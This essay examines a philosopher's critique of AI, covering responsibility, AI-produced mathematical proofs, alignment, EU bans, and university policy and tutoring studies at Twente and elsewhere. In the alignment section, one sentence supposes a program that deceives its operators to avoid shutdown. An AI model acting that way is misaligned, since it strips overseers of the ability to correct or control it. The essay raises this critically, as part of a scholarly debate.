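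No improvement in AI would refute this claim, because it applies even when the answers are correct. It is most convincing in a courtroom, where a defendant deserves reasons from someone who has to answer for the sentence. A program can't provide that, even if it accurately predicts reoffending. "Always and necessarily" is too strong, though. Human judges sometimes decide out of prejudice or tiredness, and a program might weigh exactly the considerations a good judge would. The defendant would then have good reasons, but still no one would be responsible for them.

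In mathematics the claim looks much weaker. Mathematicians accept a theorem because of its proof, which anyone with the training can check, and Khanna's team understood the spanning-tree algorithm well enough to simplify it. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes about 372 results that OpenAI released in October, when people had understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards proving it for as long as Aaronson had known her. She described the code at the centre of the proof as "some alien craziness" and couldn't read the paper without help from AI.

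Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expressed this kind of worry in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They don't think AI is a sham, since they accept that it can solve major open problems, but they say solving problems is only a "proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a mass of quick true-or-false answers could destroy this process. They also see a wider threat to intellectual work, in which years of training once taught people to ask new questions as well as to produce results.

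This supports Gertz better than anything he takes from Weizenbaum, because it comes from people who know how good the answers are. But they don't share his conclusion. They think AI could also speed up genuine understanding, depending largely on the people who control it.

Two mathematicians replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He adds that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that there is GPS. Nguyen is right that partial understanding is normal, but the comparison with GPS doesn't work, because GPS gives sailors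 the location they wanted, while a certificate that a theorem is true doesn't give someone the understanding they wanted.

The other reply is from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce. He says it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for producing papers so efficiently.

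### Existential risk and alignment

Doğan's reply resembles Gertz's objection to alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values or intentions. In his Commonweal essay, Gertz argues that this effort ignores that human values "as they are constituted today" gave rise to AI. The mathematics profession, for example, said it valued understanding but rewarded output, and an AI perfectly aligned with what it rewarded would do just what the Fields Medallists complain about.

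But alignment researchers also work on the narrower problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. A program that deceives its operators to avoid being shut down is dangerous whatever the operators value. If a love of efficiency led people to build it, they may have reason to change their values, but they would still have to deal with the program.

Gertz gives the risk of human extinction less attention. He asks why people should continue with AI if even the heads of technology companies fear it. He mentions the view that such fears are hype or misunderstanding, then concludes that from Ellul's point of view, technique, the pursuit of efficiency in everything, is a "far more fundamental threat" than AI. Technique may be the deeper cause, but a serious chance that AI will kill everyone would be more urgent than a slow loss of human values, and Gertz doesn't argue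 that the chance is small.

His slide on existential threats also leaves out people who respond to them by calling for a halt. In March 2023, two years before his talk, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that month that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut such training down. Yudkowsky asks Gertz's main question, whether anyone should build this, and answers no because he thinks AI is real and dangerous.

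### Whether ethicists and lawmakers ever refuse

Gertz had criticised other philosophers of technology in this way before. Sullins notes that at the end of the 2018 book, Gertz equates Luciano Floridi, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Shannon Vallor with techno-utopians such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Sullins thinks this "borders on straw-person arguments". Floridi, Verbeek and Vallor disagree about how much control people have over technology, but all three would rather study many separate technologies than one overwhelming force called Technology. They think people should defend or reject each technology according to whether it helps humans flourish.

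On this account, rejection is always possible, so Gertz is wrong to suggest that such ethicists have given it up. Vallor shares one of his complaints. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she draws on a warning from Nietzsche to observe that transhumanists say a lot about what they want to free people from, such as ageing and death, but much less about what they want to free them for.

Judging technologies one by one also makes sense because ChatGPT and similar tools have such varied uses. They can write a spanning-tree algorithm or forge a love letter, and a single verdict on both would be odd. The weakness of this method is that each use might be acceptable on its own while all of them together do harm. Adding a chatbot to one more help desk does little harm, but a person who no longer deals with any human being in an ordinary week has lost something.

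Nathalie Smuha's *The human condition in an algorithmized world* (2022) made much of the same criticism three years before Gertz's talk. Smuha, a researcher at KU Leuven's law faculty, argues that AI ethics takes the spread of AI for granted and so helps to legitimise it. Companies hire consultants to make their systems more ethical, which supporters call "ethics-as-a-service". This work may protect individuals from bias or invasions of privacy, but it mostly ignores harm to society as a whole. She compares it to mopping the floor while the tap is running. She also doubts the belief in inevitable progress behind it, though she accepts that technology has greatly improved human well-being.

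She proposes starting with ethics and turning to the technology afterwards. She begins with the fact that people live in relation to one another, an idea she takes from Jewish thinkers such as Emmanuel Levinas and Hannah Arendt, and asks what AI does to those relations. Unlike Gertz, she welcomes the guidelines, courses and laws she criticises. She thinks they are necessary but not sufficient, and says she isn't calling for AI to be eliminated. Her criticism is better than Gertz's because it explains what AI ethics leaves out without denying that the field's existing work is ethics.

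Emanuele Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, gives another reason to be careful about general claims. He divides the field into ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, which have different research questions and need different expertise. Gertz's description best fits work on how to build ethical principles into systems, but may not fit the rest.

Some of this work has also led lawmakers to ask whether certain uses of AI should exist at all, and to ban them. Smuha describes how the European Commission turned its expert group's ethics guidelines into a proposal for a law in 2021. Since February 2025 the resulting AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI throughout the European Union. These include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and inferring people's emotions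 at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't get around the ban on inferring emotions by making the system fairer or more accurate.

Ellul would have been surprised, since he thought politicians could not judge technology without the technicians who make it. Gertz repeats this point in the Commonweal essay, citing US congressional hearings where members understand so little that regulation ends up depending on industry insiders. Gertz could still say that the European bans cover particular uses and leave his main target alone. The Act allows general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT but requires their makers, among other things, to document their models and publish a summary of the training data.

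## What Gertz's argument means for education

Gertz thinks students who let ChatGPT write their papers are reasoning well from bad values. In his Commonweal essay, he says students write papers to get a degree, which they want so they can get a job and make money. If a paper matters only as a step towards money, it makes sense to produce it as quickly as possible. A future employer will probably want work done with ChatGPT for the same reason, so using it at university looks like good preparation. Such students won't mind that the program only strings together statistically likely words, since they never saw papers as "important in themselves".

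This is technique applied to homework, so the students who care least about their studies should delegate the most. There is some evidence for that. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, cite a 2024 study which found that students were more likely to rely on ChatGPT uncritically, in effect to cheat, when they felt "degree apathy". But if apathy makes the difference, students who care about their subject can resist delegating their work even in a society that worships efficiency.

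In the Netherlands, the broadcaster RTL found that more than half of the past year's master's theses were written wholly or partly with a chatbot (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Tweede Kamer wil landelijke AI-strategie voor mbo en hoger onderwijs*). "Partly" could mean a few corrected sentences or most of a chapter, so the figure doesn't show how many of these students wanted to avoid the work.

### Fighting AI or embracing it

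Gertz describes two camps of teachers in 2023. Traditionalists wanted oral exams and handwritten essays in class. Progressives wanted students to prompt ChatGPT for an essay, then assess and edit the result. To Gertz, fighting AI looks self-defeating, partly because plagiarism detectors can't keep up with software that plagiarises, but embracing it looks self-destructive. Hollywood's writers had gone on strike rather than work this way, so teaching students to do it may prepare them for "jobs no one really wants in a world no one really wants".

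Neither supervised exams nor lessons in prompting address students' tendency to treat essays as a means to an end. A student in an exam hall has to write her own essay but may still see it as an obstacle to earning a salary. A student who learns to prompt gets better at treating essays as output. Gertz's argument implies that an assignment should have a purpose that students can achieve only by doing it themselves.

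Gertz goes further than he needs to when he asks students to see papers as important in themselves. Hardly anyone, including the lecturer, thinks that of a second-year essay on Kant. Ilona Friso-van den Bos, an educationalist at Twente, gives a better account in an interview with Kuipers (2026), in *AI for your thesis?*. She says that writing "is not the product of learning, it is learning", because writers have to structure their ideas and make connections between them. On her view an essay is a means to understanding, and a student who has ChatGPT write it doesn't gain that understanding. So even a student who cares only about results has a reason to write, as long as understanding is one of the results she wants.

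The Commonweal essay proposes no classroom policy. Gertz's hope that people will wake up is little help to lecturers marking many essays they suspect were written with AI. But he had given practical advice seven months earlier.

### The 2023 policy recommendations

In *ChatGPT Policy Recommendations*, Gertz and Demirtas (2023) advised the University of Twente on how to respond to ChatGPT. Gertz represented the examination board for interdisciplinary sciences, and Derya Demirtas represented the board for management sciences. Examination boards decide whether students have committed fraud. The university reports that the chairs of its boards discussed the document, dated 9 February 2023.

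Gertz and Demirtas saw some use for the program. It could write an outline for a student to complete, much as a calculator makes some tasks easier. They thought it could save time in courses that treat writing as "a means to an end rather than an end-in-itself".

Most of the document is about cheating. It says that teachers can't ignore ChatGPT and probably can't detect it either, since even OpenAI's detector caught only about 26% of AI-written text. It therefore suggests making assignments as "ChatGPT-proof" as possible. Students could write by hand on campus, take oral exams, explain their reasoning, hand in a project in stages or criticise an answer from ChatGPT.

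They also recommended that:

- every teacher put a ChatGPT policy in the syllabus and explain it to students;
- boards treat any use without the teacher's express consent as academic misconduct;
- teachers never submit a detector's report as proof, but warn students in advance that suspicion could lead to an oral exam.

This was sensible advice for early 2023, except for the suggestion that a score of 0% from the plagiarism checker Turnitin could support a suspicion of ChatGPT use. The reasoning was that Turnitin couldn't detect ChatGPT at the time, but a student who wrote every word herself might also score 0%.

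Much of the advice is what Gertz later called fighting AI. He could call the advice a stopgap, since the document offers these assignments as something to try "in the meantime". The comparison to a calculator is harder to reconcile with the essay. In the essay he worries that people treat writing as a mere means, whereas the document accepts that some courses do so and says ChatGPT may be useful to them. The document seems more reasonable here, because an engineering student who needs a readable summary of her measurements doesn't betray her humanity by getting help with the sentences.

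### Twente's decision to embrace AI

In July 2023 the University of Twente announced that it "embraces" developments in AI. It called tools like ChatGPT indispensable in education and research, while insisting that studying remains a human endeavour. Its *Latest update on AI in education* says the university did not believe in a "rat race" between AI and detection software, and preferred to adapt its teaching and assessment. The university therefore agreed with Gertz that fighting AI was hopeless, but chose to embrace it, which he considers self-destructive.

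Kim Schildkamp, a professor of teacher development at Twente, thought the main question was how to use AI to improve education. She argued that the answer depends on the learning goal, and that ChatGPT can help when the goal is something other than thinking skills, such as correct spelling and grammar. This needs care, since a program that corrects a student's spelling may not make him any better at spelling. But her principle is sound if it means that students may delegate what a course isn't trying to teach them. It also lets teachers decide about one assignment at a time, which Gertz's essay doesn't help them do.

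Schildkamp was enthusiastic but had reservations. She said students need relationships with teachers and fellow students to learn well, and she worried that some couldn't afford the better, paid versions of ChatGPT.

The tools remove an obstacle for some students. Sven Braster, a severely dyslexic sociology student in Nijmegen, told Vox's *How AI is turning education upside down* that he uses ChatGPT to check his language and spelling. Before a philosophy exam he asked it to explain Karl Popper's view of the social sciences, summarised the explanation in his own words and asked whether the summary was accurate. He also went to the lectures and did the reading, and got a 7.5 out of 10. Braster was not using the program to escape from thinking, but to help him express his thoughts, which dyslexia had made harder. He suspects, however, that many other students mostly use ChatGPT to offload work,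 so he agrees with Gertz about them.

The University of Twente, Gertz's employer, has not changed course on AI. In *UT takes first step toward a shared vision on artificial intelligence* (2025), its Executive Board calls AI "not a passing trend" and appeals to people's judgement rather than imposing strict limits. Gertz objects to this kind of starting point in AI ethics.

The university published a fuller policy for education and research in 2026. Wiebke Eberhardt, the university's head of policy, said in *Vijf vragen over het nieuwe AI-beleid* (ter Denge, 2026) that the policy doesn't list what students may and may not do, because learning goals differ between programmes. She also said that there was no general answer to when AI use becomes fraud, and that examination boards look at individual cases.

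The wording of some of the 2023 advice has barely changed. The University of Twente's *What is the essential advice for UT teachers on AI and assessment?* leaves the decision to individual instructors unless a wider policy exists, and tells them to speak only of "suspected use". Boards may now consider a detector's report as evidence, along with the work itself and an oral follow-up. Caution about evidence was wise. *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* (Linthorst, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, cleared a student of fraud although his thesis contained AI hallucinations, and made clear that a finding of fraud requires good evidence.

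Gertz discussed universities again in his Wageningen lecture, "Irresistible Artificial Intelligence". In their description, which the University of Twente reprinted, the organisers acknowledged that AI "can help us to study, do research and teach". They then asked whether there could be more to its "apparently irresistible attraction", and what students and academics can do about it. They left both questions open, and the wording is theirs rather than Gertz's.

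### Who answers for what a chatbot writes

The philosophers Gene Flenady and Robert Sparrow also connect AI in education with responsibility, but they blame universities more than students. They start with Plato's worry that written words reach readers who can't question the author. Universities have dealt with this by naming authors, who can defend what they wrote, and by training students to assess it. Generative AI brings the problem back because nobody answers for the words it produces.

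Their argument goes like this:

1. To tell someone that something is true is to take on a responsibility to defend it with reasons.
2. Machines can't be responsible for anything.
3. So a chatbot can't really tell students anything, even when its output is accurate.
4. Universities fill the gap by making students responsible for the output.
5. But students often can't assess it yet, which is why they need a teacher.

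Flenady and Sparrow call this outcome perverse, because teachers should take responsibility for students before students take it for themselves. They conclude that AI is not a tutor or a collaborator, though they think a total ban is neither possible nor desirable.

The University of Twente, for example, requires students who use AI to declare in an appendix that they reviewed the content and take "full responsibility" for it. That is fair for a student who had a program tidy her grammar, but much less fair for a first-year student who asked AI to explain quantum mechanics.

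Gertz would find the premise about machines familiar, since he and Demirtas wrote that ChatGPT can't be an author because nobody can hold it accountable. But he is mainly interested in people who want to get rid of responsibility, while Flenady and Sparrow describe students who get too much of it. Both can happen in the same course, as when a student uses ChatGPT to avoid forming a view on Plato and then signs a statement accepting responsibility for the view it gave her.

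Flenady and Sparrow's argument is stronger against calling the tool a "tutor" than against using it. People also learn from flashcards and from textbooks whose authors are dead, and a lecturer who builds a chatbot into her course can take responsibility for its mistakes. Their more worrying claim is that students who write with and for machines will stop caring about the standards of their discipline. They think students acquire those standards from teachers who take an interest in them.

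### Tutoring and having the work done

Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of a typical group to about the 62nd percentile. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) write in *One Click Away* that human tutoring produces about that gain on average.

In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. The experiment is good evidence for Gertz's warning about dependence, at least when students let the machine do the work.

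There is less evidence on writing. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used EEG to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays. It found differences in neural engagement between those who had AI help and those who didn't. But people who have less to do will show different brain activity, so the difference alone doesn't show that they learned less.

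AI tutoring can help students learn. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a randomized trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, though it registered its plans in advance. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* says the company designed the feature to address the concern that AI lets students skip the effort that learning requires.

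Two other experiments involved university students. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students a textbook and randomly assigned them to have no AI tutor, one they could use only after reading by themselves, or one they could use without restriction. AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the AI for their own classes. Their students gained 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that were mostly supervised paper exams, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59.

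AI tutors may match human tutors on some material. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from both, to within a quarter of a standard deviation, on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Flenady and Sparrow could accept this, since they never denied that a bullshitter can be accurate. But the result shows that students can learn a lot from something that takes no responsibility for them.

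Access to an AI tutor achieves much less on its own. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. They randomly assigned whole grades to either the usual remedial mathematics sessions or sessions on the learning site Khan Academy. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The gain from the Khan Academy sessions was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the site would be expected to achieve without AI. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

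Students can easily resist AI when it won't do the work for them. That partly supports Gertz, because it suggests that many students are drawn to chatbots to avoid effort rather than to learn. But shy or confused students also avoid asking human teachers for help, and some of these students may not have known what to ask.

Liu and colleagues report the most discouraging result, from a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Participation in the course's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from existing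 learning activities. Some of that fall could be harmless if students asked the tutor questions instead of searching the course pages for answers, but given the lower grades, they seem to have lost something useful.

### What test scores can't settle

Exams taken without AI are a fair test of whether students have become dependent on it, and the results so far are evidence against the general claim that AI in the classroom destroys learning. But exams can't show why a student used ChatGPT or whether the job they are studying for is worth wanting. A student who wants a better grade only for the salary is still doing what Gertz complains about, even if an excellent AI tutor helps them get it.

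Other measures come closer to Gertz's concern. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomized trial in which students found classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important when their teachers used AI. The last result is roughly what Gertz would expect when teachers treat teaching as a task to finish quickly. Researchers could also check whether students who have used AI for a year still choose to write anything when no grade depends on it.

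*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a way to discourage students from handing in AI-written homework without fighting AI or embracing it. Some students in a ten-week probability course handed in written homework that nobody graded, and staff graded them on small-group tutorials instead. These students had little reason to hand in a chatbot's answers, because the homework was useful only for learning probability. Judging by the in-class exams both groups took, they learned more than classmates who had graded homework and were advised not to use AI. Some of the gain may have come from extra time, since weekly sessions were optional for many of those classmates.
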